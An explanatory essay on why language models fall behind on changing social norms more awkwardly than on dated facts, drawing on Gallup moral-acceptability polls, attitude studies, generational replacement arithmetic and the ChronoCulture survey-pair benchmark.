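# Why social norms are harder than facts to keep current in trained models

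## Dated facts, social norms and how a model falls behind on each

A large language model learns nearly everything it can do from text that people wrote, which its developers collect up to some date. Later changes are missing from the model until somebody supplies them. If a country gets a new head of government, for example, the model still gives the old name. Social norms, meaning roughly what the people in a group accept and expect of one another, also go out of date, and a model trained on older writing may give advice that suits the writers better than the person asking. Researchers have worked on the factual problem far more than on the social one, and the two differ in ways that affect how to fix them.

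### How training ties a model to a period

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model receives text with a piece hidden, in most current models the next word, and computes how probable each possible word is. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual word slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Nobody needs to label sentences as facts or social norms. The training text can include both "Paris is the capital of France" and "he hoped nobody would see him pushing the pram", which carries an unstated assumption about fathers. The training cutoff is the date after which no further text enters this process.

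Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, so developers fine-tune it to answer questions helpfully, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The survey *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which covers ways to keep models up to date, divides this further training into two stages. During instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. During alignment, people judge the model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to bring later outputs closer to what people want.

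*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of alignment. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices, called preference data, to score answers in a way that reproduces them. A formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that each answer is chosen. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, while a one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

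A chatbot's training has at least two dates, the cutoff of its text and the period in which people made the judgements used to train it. The model learns what those people considered rude or suitable at the time, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a rule.

### A fact with a start and an end

A dated fact is the one accepted answer to a question from a known start date to a known end date. Olaf Scholz was Chancellor of Germany from 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025, when Friedrich Merz succeeded him. Suppose a model has a training cutoff in January 2025. If asked in March 2025 who the chancellor is, it answers "Scholz" and is right. If asked again in June, it gives the same answer and is wrong, though the model has not changed.

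Errors of this sort are easy to find and correct. Anyone can find the mistake by checking a public record, which also gives the date the old answer expired. The correction replaces one name with another, and anyone can test it by asking the question again and comparing the answer with the record. The old answer remains correct for questions about 2023.

Many facts don't change on a clear date. A city's population changes every day, and scientists revise estimates without agreeing on when the old figure stopped being valid. Engineers have mostly built their tools for dated facts, which are the simplest case.

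### What makes something a social norm

People use "norm" for what is common, what is right and what the law requires. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri offers a definition that distinguishes these meanings. A rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it, and that enough other people expect them to follow it, possibly with a penalty for those who do not.

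People's preference for following a social norm depends on their beliefs about what others do and expect of them. Someone cutting a cake may want the largest slice and still cut evenly, because she expects others to do so and thinks they would hold her to it. If she stopped believing this, she would take the largest slice. Bicchieri points out that brushing one's teeth is different, since people do it whether or not they expect others to.

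What people do, what they think one should do and what they believe others expect can all differ, so neither behaviour nor personal opinion is enough to identify a norm. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and thereby create a debt. An observer would have seen hardly any favours repaid, even though the duty to repay explains why the Ik worked at night. In the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed in one Oregon study were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

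Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that require people to give something up, and classes traffic rules and etiquette as conventions. Most other writers define it more broadly. In their review of research on the subject, Gelfand, Nunn and Gavrilets (2024) count any implicit or explicit rule that guides and constrains behaviour. Computer scientists also tend to use the broader definition, and include dress codes and greetings.

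Studies of language models mostly measure attitudes in surveys, which are simpler than what either definition describes. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which have put the same questions to people in many countries over several decades. Researchers look at the response distribution, the share of a population that chooses each answer. They can then compare a model's answers with successive surveys and estimate its lag, which is how many years the attitudes it reports are behind the most recent survey.

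Attitudes are an imperfect measure of norms. A respondent who tells an interviewer that something is acceptable is giving her own opinion, which doesn't show what she does or what she thinks her neighbours expect. The error can run in either direction. The Oregon landlords had privately dropped a rule that they thought their peers still held, while in other cases people endorse a rule in public and break it at home. Surveys remain the best long record available, but a model that matches one perfectly may still be wrong about the norm because it has matched only opinions.

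### Four ways in which norms differ from dated facts

The chancellorship changed hands in a day. Stanczak and colleagues contrast this sudden kind of update with a gradual one, the acceptance of remote work. Many people once thought remote work unprofessional or less productive, but many industries now accept it. A model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic could repeat the older view. The example is less gradual than it looks, because the pandemic itself was abrupt.

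In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) mathematically model a population whose members all have AI assistants. Conditions drift slightly at each step and occasionally undergo a much larger shock. People adapt by closing a fixed fraction of the gap between their values and the new conditions at every step. If that fraction is a tenth and nothing else influences them, about half of the gap remains after seven steps. A sudden change in circumstances can therefore produce a slow change in values, though this is an assumption of the model rather than an observed result.

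In the same equations, each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and moves it some fraction of the way towards the user's current values at every step. If those values drift at a steady speed, the estimate eventually trails them by the speed divided by the fraction, so a fraction of one tenth leaves it ten steps' worth of drift behind. A model that nobody updates has a fraction of zero, and it falls further behind for as long as the drift continues. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that an assistant with an outdated estimate of its user's values could pull the user back towards those old values.

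Extending the trend cannot correct for such drift, because norms also reverse. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a study of how models represent national values, cites several Soviet successor states that moved back towards traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s.

Unlike a term of office, a social norm has no definite end date. Bicchieri discusses the rule against premarital sex, which regulates behaviour that others cannot see. If couples take precautions and few teenagers become pregnant, people may go on believing that nearly everyone obeys the rule while support for it dwindles. Practice might then change ten years before expectations do, and it is unclear which date a database should record.

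Legal rules, like social norms, change over time and rest on vague general terms. Robin Hanson's essay *When Lawyers Sing*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes how each decision under a system of precedent applies existing law and becomes material for later decisions. Lawyers define their terms, review earlier usage and give the most weight to the highest courts' rulings. People apply informal norms without such procedures, in ordinary words, with feeling, and under the influence of recent politics, songs and novels. Those who shift a norm usually present each small change as a better application of a value that everyone already holds, and the small changes add up to a large one.

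If Hanson is right, people writing during such a change will often not describe it as a change, so a program has little text from which to learn when it happened. The essay offers no data, and it concedes that lawyers also change the law while denying it. Still, the difference in record-keeping seems real. Tamir (2021), in *Constitutional Norm Entrepreneuring*, describes it in the terms of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, for whom a mature legal system has secondary rules that let officials ascertain, introduce and eliminate the rules governing conduct. A parliament can repeal a statute from a stated day, but nobody has the power to repeal a rule of politeness. Tamir does argue that the unwritten norms of constitutional politics change through a few recognisable mechanisms, though knowing these would be more useful for explaining a change than for dating it.

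Unlike dated facts, social norms vary between communities. The name of the German chancellor is the same whether someone asks in Munich or Lagos. Norms belong to a population, which on Bicchieri's definition may be a nation or a group of a few people. Stanczak and colleagues imagine a model that suggests going to a bar for the evening to someone in a region where drinking is illegal or socially unacceptable, though the suggestion would be ordinary elsewhere. The same advice can also be out of date in one town and current in the next, so a claim that it is outdated needs to specify the community.

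People who disagree about who is chancellor can look it up, but looking up a norm often shows that opinion is divided. Saha and colleagues report that 70.1% of Bangladeshis surveyed in 1996 called army rule a "very bad" way of governing the country, compared with 38.9% in 2018. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that accepts one correct answer, as tests of factual knowledge do, would have missed the change. The question measures a political attitude more than a rule of conduct, but the same can happen with either. Of the question-and-country pairs in Saha and colleagues' collection where opinion had shifted, 68.2% kept the same most common answer.

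### Whether a norm is just another fact

One might object that these contrasts depend on how the question is phrased. For example, "What share of Canadians accepted abortion in 2022?" specifies a place and a date and has one correct answer. On this view, norms are facts about populations, and a developer only needs to supply up-to-date figures to keep a model current.

The objection is right as far as it goes. The result of a 2022 survey is a dated fact, and an unusually durable one, because no later survey can change what people answered in 2022. Models do not yet report such figures well. Canadian attitudes to abortion moved markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Saha and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, predicted similar distributions of answers for both years. A table of survey results could fix this kind of failure.

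People seldom ask for the survey figure, however. They ask for help with a wedding invitation or with telling an employer about a pregnancy, and they mention neither a year nor a norm. To reply usefully, the model has to assume some view of what is normal. It is then acting on a norm by default, which means letting the norm shape the answer to a question about something else, rather than reporting the norm to someone who asked about it. People constantly act on norms by default too. Bicchieri describes norms as default rules that a situation calls up from memory, mostly without deliberation. A stored survey figure helps the model act on a norm only if something prompts the model to consult it.

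There is some evidence that models can reach a goal without following the social norms that apply to it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated everyday scenes in which a planner could reach a goal either politely or rudely, for example by using a crosswalk or by cutting across the road. The instructions named the goal but not the norm. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. A hint about the general category of norm improved compliance, and stating the specific rule improved it further, so the models could often behave acceptably once prompted.

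The researchers then tried several kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro. Describing the relevant objects and people in the scene helped more than supplying the five most relevant entries from a bank of 150,000 general norms, which counts against the idea that a better reference table would be enough. The result isn't evidence about models falling behind, though, because waiting one's turn and turning off the tap are old rules that few people dispute, and the models had to interpret pictures as well as plan.

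*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar gap without pictures. It compared ten language models and 47 people on a standard questionnaire about values and on choices in concrete scenarios. The values the models declared only weakly matched the values in their choices, and the same was true of the people. A developer could therefore correct everything a model reports about present-day attitudes without changing its unprompted advice.

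A model might also make up for its outdated training by learning norms from the people it deals with. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) think it will have to, because norms change too fast and vary too much between communities for pre-trained knowledge to track. They tested this ability with 48 invented rules, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer program joined a group of programs solving difficult exam questions together. If its message broke the group's hidden rule, the others replied only "No response." and it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

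A newcomer given only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped considerably, but more with some types of rule than others. The programs also copied the group's meaningless quirks along with the rule, and kept doing so when the experimenters penalised it. Because the rules were invented, no program could have seen them in training. But invented rules don't test whether a model can overcome an old norm, which it usually has to do when learning a new one.

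### Who raised the problem

Concern about the norms in training text predates today's chatbots. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 report led by the AI company DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues listed 21 risks, including that models may repeat norms that exclude people. One of their examples was a model that assumes a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child. They traced such harms largely to the choice of training text.

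By 2024, little technical research had addressed how to keep a model's social norms current. In their survey, Wu and colleagues wrote that models need to adapt to changing values and social norms, and they listed the methods that could update each kind of information. Retrieval, in which a model consults outside documents before answering, could update facts and specialist knowledge. Model editing, which changes one stored association without retraining the whole model, could update facts. For values and preferences, they listed only continual learning, which means repeated further training. Researchers had not yet explored editing at the stage where models learn from human preferences, and Wu and colleagues noted that no benchmark was dedicated to keeping a model's values current.

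A year later Stanczak and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. They wrote that researchers had extensively studied editing and continual learning as ways to update facts, but that the use of these methods to change norms "remains underexplored". They added that even factual updates still cause serious problems. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how hate speech changes over time, observed that most time-sensitive tests of language models also concern facts about entities and events. Saha and colleagues made the same complaint in October 2026 and responded with a benchmark of 10,360 pairs of older and newer survey results from 72 countries.

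## Which norms change quickly and which slowly

How far a model falls behind on a norm depends on how fast people are changing their views of it. In long-running surveys, the share of Americans who accepted gay and lesbian relationships rose by 31 percentage points between 2001 and 2022, while opinion of adultery hardly changed. In 2022, a model that reflected only the attitudes of 2001 would have greatly understated acceptance of gay and lesbian relationships, though it would still have described views of adultery fairly accurately.

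### Twenty-five years of one American poll

Every May since 2001, the polling company Gallup has read Americans a list of behaviours and asked whether each is morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. The list now has 20 items. Gallup (2023) gives the yearly results up to that year, and Gallup (2026) and Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* add results from the May 2026 poll. The table shows the share who called each behaviour acceptable, except in the top row, which comes from a separate question about the law. It measures the speed of change up to 2022 because several of the series peaked that year.

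| Question | First reading | 2022 | Points per year to 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law should recognise same-sex marriage | 27% (1996) | 71% | +1.7 | 65% (2026) |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 71% | +1.5 | 62% (2026) |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 45% (2002) | 70% | +1.3 | 58% (2026) |
| Sex between an unmarried man and woman | 53% (2001) | 76% | +1.1 | 65% (2026) |
| Divorce | 59% (2001) | 81% | +1.0 | 74% (2026) |
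| Married people having an affair | 7% (2001) | 9% | +0.1 | 8% (2025) |
| Wearing animal fur | 60% (2001) | 60% | 0.0 | 57% (2026) |
| The death penalty | 63% (2001) | 55% | −0.4 | 52% (2026) |
| Medical testing on animals | 65% (2001) | 52% | −0.6 | 48% (2023) |

The norms that have changed fastest all concern sex and family life, but so does disapproval of affairs, one of the most stable. Frank Newport, in Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, calls this disapproval "a remarkably robust norm". He attributes the changes in other norms to a growing belief that people may make their own choices about sex and marriage. That would be consistent with continued disapproval of affairs, since an affair usually breaks a promise to somebody else.

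Rules against harming or cheating other people are probably the slowest to change, though Gallup's list is a poor test of this because it has no question about theft or lying, on which a pollster would expect nearly everyone to agree. According to the theory of morality as cooperation, moral rules evolved to solve recurring problems of living together. Those problems don't go away in a decade or two, so the rules should be stable. But people who agree that harm is wrong can still change their minds about which harms are justified. Acceptance of animal testing has fallen steadily, while acceptance of the death penalty rose from 63% in 2001 to 71% in 2006 and then fell to 54% in 2020.

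Small changes in these series can be hard to interpret because the question wording sometimes changes too. Gallup found that acceptance of polygamy rose from 7% in 2003 to 23% in 2022, but in 2011 it changed the question from a husband with several wives to a married person with several spouses. Wording conventions can also change faster than the attitudes they express. Gallup asked about "homosexual behavior" in 2004 and "gay or lesbian relations" by 2009, while acceptance rose only from 42% to 49%.

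### Everyday manners

Opinion polls mostly cover controversies, which might make norms in general look more changeable than they are. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, studied ordinary manners instead. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate, on a six-point scale, how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours are in ten settings, such as laughing in a library or kissing in a job interview. Twelve of the behaviours were also in a survey from 2000 to 2003, so the researchers could measure about twenty years of change in 22 societies.

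The study found very little change over twenty years. People generally still thought the same behaviours inappropriate, and the average rating across all behaviours rose by only 0.03 points. The largest increases were for crying, at 0.56 points, and listening to music on headphones, at 0.48. People became stricter about flirting and arguing, whose ratings fell by 0.34 and 0.31 points. These changes were small but consistent across societies. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies and listening to music on headphones in 21.

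Headphones are the study's closest example of etiquette around new technology, though they were already old in 2000. Their rating moved by only about a tenth of the scale's range in twenty years, while acceptance of gay relationships in Gallup's poll moved by nearly a third of its range in about the same time. The comparison is rough because one measure is an average rating and the other is a percentage. Eriksson and colleagues added a question about using a mobile phone, but the earlier survey didn't have one, so nobody can calculate a trend. The etiquette of a new device probably changes fastest in its first few years, before researchers ask about it. Conduct in an emergency can change faster than an annual survey could record, as when people in many countries stopped shaking hands within weeks in early 2020.

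The study is a limited measure of how quickly norms change. Its samples were not representative, more than half of the participants were students, and two points in time can't distinguish a steady change from a sudden one. But these limits don't easily explain the overall stability, which suggests that a model trained entirely on text from 2003 would still give mostly sound advice on how to behave on a bus. Its advice might be a little too strict about crying and too permissive about flirting.

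### Attitudes towards groups of people

Norms about how to treat a group of people depend partly on attitudes toward that group. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) tracked such attitudes using 9.5 million responses that Americans gave on a public website between 2007 and 2024. Visitors rated their preference between two groups, such as thin and fat people, on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. They also took a timed sorting test, which measures how much faster a person pairs, for example, thin people with good words than fat people with good words. Because the visitors were volunteers, the researchers weighted each month's results to keep the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics constant.

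Over the whole period, stated bias fell by 86% for sexuality and 102% for race, where the average ended slightly on the other side of neutral. It fell by 33% for age, 33% for body weight and 42% for disability. Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that attitudes to sexuality, race and skin tone change faster than attitudes to the body. The timed test supports this conclusion more strongly, since bias about sexuality fell by 61% and bias about race by 24%, while bias about age stayed flat and bias about weight grew by 13%.

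For stated attitudes, though, the ranking depends partly on measuring change in percentages. Bias about race and bias about weight fell by nearly the same amount on the seven-point scale (0.32 and 0.31 points), but the percentages differ greatly because bias about weight started three times as high. Bias about sexuality fell fastest by either measure, dropping 0.53 points, but the rest of the order is less certain.

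It is hard to tell whether norms about gender roles change quickly or slowly. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers estimated that at past rates it would take at least 134 years for people to stop associating men with careers and women with family on a timed test. They estimated 37 years for people to stop associating men with science and women with the arts. Those rates are very slow, but the test measures associations, not rules of conduct. People can drop the rule that mothers should stay at home long before they stop pairing "woman" with "family" faster than with "career".

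### Countries that move in different directions

A norm can change at different speeds in different countries, so results from one country can't give a single speed for the world. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used World Values Survey interviews with 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. For each of the 40 values questions asked in every round, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the country averages were spread in each round. The spread increased for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is justifiable, and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

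Some countries changed much faster than others, and a few moved in opposite directions. The growing spread between countries doesn't show this by itself or measure how fast norms change, since countries that all changed quickly at the same rate would stay equally far apart. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The share of Australians who thought obedience important in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in the latest round, while in Pakistan the share rose from 32% to 49%. A developer who applied the Australian trend to Pakistan would make the model's answers worse.

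The Australian figure fell by 21 points in at most about forty years, or at least half a point a year. That suggests views on parental authority changed at a rate between those for adultery and homosexuality, though one question in one country is weak evidence for a ranking. Religious norms are even harder to rank. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries diverged more on questions that set personal freedom against obedience, but not on questions that set religion and tradition against secular views. This finding is about gaps between countries, so it doesn't show how fast religious norms change within any one of them.

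### When opinion turns back

In the table of Gallup's results, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 but has since fallen to 65%. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) traces most of the decline to Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats' support stayed at 87%. Over the same four years, the share of Republicans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points to 35%, a level last seen between 2005 and 2014.

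Part of the national fall may be noise. About 750 people answer each item on the moral list, so each result has a margin of error of five points either way, and the difference between two polls has a margin of about seven. Measuring from the highest year also makes any later fall look bigger. But chance is unlikely to explain why acceptance of gay relationships has stayed between 62% and 64% for four years, after readings of 69% and 71%.

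Charlesworth and colleagues found the same reversal in a much larger dataset. Between 2021 and 2024, both kinds of test showed increased bias on all seven topics they studied, which by then included transgender people. Young people, whose bias had earlier fallen the most, now showed the largest increases. The researchers suggest hostile political rhetoric as a cause, though a pandemic and considerable economic trouble occurred in the same years.

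The reversal also contradicted a forecast that had been working well. In the previous paper of the series, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, Charlesworth and Banaji reported that attitudes from 2017 to 2020 had largely followed the path their statistical model predicted from earlier data. The same approach predicted that Americans' stated preference for straight over gay people would disappear by 2024, but it grew. Updating a trained model by extending the trend would have worked for four years and then moved it in the wrong direction.

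When opinion reverses, a more outdated model can be more accurate. The share of Americans who found gay relationships acceptable was 60% in 2016, 71% in 2022 and 62% in 2026, so a model ten years behind would be more accurate than one four years behind. If a model answered 63%, that number alone would not show whether the answer reflected opinion in 2015, 2017, 2019 or the present.

### Generational replacement and changing one's mind

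Average opinion in a population can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Suppose that each year 2% of adults die and the same number of young people take their place. If 70% of the new adults accept a behaviour that only 40% of those who died accepted, acceptance rises by 2% of 30 points, or 0.6 points a year. The 2% is probably a little high, since an adult life of sixty years would imply about 1.7%.

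The 30-point gap between young and old is realistic for a contested norm. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 81% of adults under 35 found gay relationships acceptable, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over. If people entering the adult population share the younger group's views and those dying share the older group's, generational replacement would raise acceptance by about 0.7 points a year. Acceptance actually rose by 1.5 points a year between 2001 and 2022. On these figures, replacement explains less than half of the rise and the rest must come from adults who changed their minds, though the age gap may have been different then.

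Adults seem to update most of their attitudes less than one might think. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test that uses the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed some people three times, two years apart. If people form their views early and keep them, their answers will still vary a little between interviews, but around a fixed point, so the first interview should predict the third as well as the second does. If people update their views, any change between the first two interviews should persist, so the second interview should predict the third better than the first does.

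Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, using data from 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed but somewhat closer to the pattern of settled views. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

This may be consistent with Gallup's series, even though acceptance of gay relationships rose there from 44% to 58% during the same eight years. Most of the 183 questions were about less prominent issues. The test also measures whether individuals change relative to other people. If everyone became slightly more accepting at about the same rate, the first interview would still predict who was most accepting at the third, and the test would indicate settled views. It is therefore weaker evidence against a whole population drifting together than against individuals changing independently.

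Other researchers dispute how settled adults are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the case for stability rests on short studies, whereas longer ones have found that people change after major life transitions. It uses six long-running studies to develop an account that allows for both early influence and later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that both sides should ask how much adults change rather than whether they do. That question is more useful for keeping a model current, because a small shift among all adults can outweigh generational replacement.

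In data from before 2020, Charlesworth and colleagues most often found that every generation was moving in the same direction and that younger generations were moving faster. In that pattern, generational replacement adds to a change already under way among people of all ages.

The recent reversal happened too fast for generational replacement to explain it. With 2% of adults replaced each year, only 8% are new after four years, so acceptance could fall by at most 8 points even if everyone who died had approved and every newcomer disapproved. Among Republicans, it fell by 21 points. Some people who approved may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, but the national figures also suggest that people changed their minds. Replacement should have raised national acceptance by nearly 3 points between 2022 and 2026. Instead it fell by 9, so acceptance among people who were adults throughout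 must have fallen by about 12 points, give or take the polls' margin of error.

### What a lag costs

The size of the error is the speed of the change times the length of the lag, as long as opinion keeps moving in one direction. If a norm changes only by generational replacement, at 0.6 points a year, a model five years behind is wrong by 3 points. At 3 points a year, the same model is wrong by 15. An error about a dated fact doesn't grow in this way.

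Most lag is arguably harmless. A 3-point error is smaller than the margin of error in Gallup's own polls, so a model with that error would be about as accurate as a fresh survey. For adultery, fur and most everyday manners, the error would be even smaller after twenty years. If a developer corrected the model on such norms every year using the latest poll, the corrections would mostly reflect sampling noise.

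That argument holds for most norms most of the time, but it relies on long-term averages, and opinion sometimes moves much faster. In 2019, 42% of Americans called abortion morally acceptable and 50% called it wrong. By 2022, 52% called it acceptable and 38% called it wrong. The share calling it acceptable rose by a little over 3 points a year, which was enough to reverse which view was more common. In 2022, a model with attitudes from 2019 would have described the majority view incorrectly.

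National averages also hide larger errors for some groups. The 9-point fall in acceptance of gay relationships since 2022 combines almost no change among Democrats with a 21-point fall among Republicans. Someone who asks a model how conservative relatives are likely to react to a same-sex wedding needs the Republican figure, for which a four-year lag is serious. People probably also ask for advice more often about changing norms than about those everyone takes for granted, although none of these surveys can confirm it.

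Slow change is also harder to detect. If the margin of error on the difference between two polls is about seven points, two single polls must be about twelve years apart to reliably show change in a norm that moves 0.6 points a year. For a norm that moves 3 points a year, they must be a little over two years apart, and by then a model that nobody has updated is already about seven points off.

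## Testing models question by question against old and new surveys

Surveys that repeat a question over decades can also show whether a model's estimate of public opinion changes with the year. Saha and colleagues designed the ChronoCulture benchmark to check this. They asked six models to predict how people in a country had answered the same question in an earlier year and a later one, then compared the predictions with the actual surveys. The models often came close to one of the two surveys, but where opinion had changed, they mostly predicted similar answers for both years.

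### Building the pairs

The questions come from the World Values Survey (1995–2022) and the International Social Survey Programme (1985–2022). Saha and colleagues chose questions asked at least twice with the same ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They left out questions about how often people do something, and required at least 500 respondents for each question, country and year. For each of the remaining 408 questions, they paired a country's oldest available survey with its newest. They weighted the respondents so that each survey better reflected the population.

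One pair concerns whether people worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. In France, 46.5% agreed or strongly agreed in 2010, compared with 17.4% in 2020.

As that example suggests, many of the questions are not about social norms. The largest group, 106 questions, covers government, democracy and institutions. Another 74 cover family, health and social attitudes, and some of the 99 on religion and national identity touch on morals. The overall results therefore measure how well models follow public attitudes in general, and the results for separate topics are more informative about norms.

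### Asking for a whole distribution

Each prompt gives the country, the year, the question and the possible answers, and the model estimates what percentage of people would choose each answer. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the year. A third version leaves the year out.

Researchers could instead read a response distribution from the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as its next word, or have it write a long series of sample answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these methods on surveys of opinion and taste, scoring each prediction by the share of responses it put on the wrong answers. GPT-4's average error was 0.55 using its internal probabilities, 0.28 using sample answers and 0.23 when it stated percentages. The internal probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer an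 equal share, which produced an error of 0.36.

Models therefore perform close to their best when they state percentages. Anthropic's Claude Opus, for example, made errors 44% larger when it wrote sample answers than when it stated percentages. A model can describe a population's views fairly well and still produce answers that don't reflect them. Saha and colleagues asked for percentages, so their results show what models can report about attitudes when asked, which is easier than acting on a norm by default.

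### Measuring how far opinion moved

Saha and colleagues measure the change between two surveys by adding up the share of respondents who chose each answer, from one end of the scale to the other, and comparing the running totals. The table shows this calculation for the Bangladeshi question about whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
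|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last gap is always zero because both totals reach 100%. The other three average 25.2 points, which gives a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.25 on a range from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 would mean that everyone had moved from one end of the answer scale to the other. Here, the average answer moved about three quarters of a step towards "very good" on a three-step scale.

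The measure accounts for the order of the answers. If a tenth of the population moves from "very bad" to "fairly bad", the distance is a third as large as if they had moved to "very good". Counting the responses that changed category would give the same result in both cases.

Some of the distance between two surveys is due to chance. Saha and colleagues simulated pairs of surveys with 500 respondents each, drawn from a population whose opinions had not changed, and found a typical distance of 0.016. They class a pair as stable if its distance is at most 0.03, which chance alone could produce. Larger changes are moderate below 0.10, strong from 0.10 to 0.20, and very strong above that. About a quarter of the real pairs are stable and just over half are moderate. Only 4% show a very strong change, as Bangladesh does, even though many pairs span two or three decades.

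### Why one correct answer is the wrong yardstick

Tests of dated facts don't need a measure like this. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, generate such tests automatically from databases that record when each entry was valid. They select facts that have exactly one value at any moment, such as who holds a particular office in a particular country. A program can then write the question, look up the answer and mark the model's response. When the office changes hands, updating the database also updates the test. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025), a study of how researchers score questions about time, found that existing benchmarks mostly mark each answer as right or wrong.

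Survey questions about norms don't meet the condition that Kim and colleagues rely on, because different people give different answers at the same time. A test designer who wants one correct answer usually has to take the most common one. A model that had learned nothing about Bangladesh since 1996 would then get full marks for 2018, as it would in about two thirds of the pairs where opinion shifted.

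Scoring against the most common answer can also produce the opposite error, where the correct answer changes although opinion has barely moved. In 1987, Americans asked about conflict between unemployed people and people with jobs most often said it was "not very strong" (43.3%), just ahead of "strong" (39.2%). By 1992, "strong" was ahead, by 40.4% to 38.8%. The distance between the two surveys is only 0.024, yet the correct answer would have changed. The most common answer changed in 8.5% of stable pairs.

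Saha and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B in the single-answer format, using pairs with a clear most common answer in each year. Where opinion was stable, the model chose correctly for both years in 86.3% of pairs. Where opinion changed strongly and the most common answer switched, it was correct for both years in only 11.9%. A single-answer test can therefore show when a model misses a change in the most common answer, but not when it misses the more frequent changes that leave that answer the same.

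The size of the minority often affects what advice is sensible, so the majority answer may not be enough, even though an assistant usually has to give one piece of advice. A host planning a party would probably do something that 5% of the guests disapprove of, but might reconsider if 45% did, although most guests approve in both cases.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 tests of cultural knowledge and concluded that most treat culture as a set of fixed facts or simple attitudes. They recommend that designers record disagreement as part of the data. One practical reason to do so is that people can split almost evenly, as they did on some scenarios in *Whose Norms?* (2026) when researchers asked them to choose between a cultural expectation and a personal preference.

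### Getting both years right

A model might fail on Bangladesh because it knows little about the country, not because it missed a change there. To reduce this problem, Saha and colleagues asked each question without a year and measured how far the answer was from every available survey. They then kept the 75% of question-and-country combinations with the closest match, which left 7,767 pairs for each model. Combinations with more surveys have more chances of a close match, so they ranked these separately.

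In the next table, a prediction counts as accurate if it is within 0.10 of the survey. The number of pairs is for the whole benchmark, and the other columns give the range across the six models after filtering. The last column leaves out pairs for which a model gave identical answers.

| Change in opinion | Pairs | Accurate for both years | Both answers closer to the same survey | Identical answers for both years | Median size of predicted change, as a share of the real one |
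|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 2,607 | 54–80% | – | – | – |
| Moderate | 5,535 | 44–66% | 82–89% | 16–56% | 60–95% |
| Strong | 1,828 | 23–37% | 76–85% | 12–46% | 38–50% |
| Very strong | 390 | 10–20% | 67–79% | 10–33% | 26–40% |

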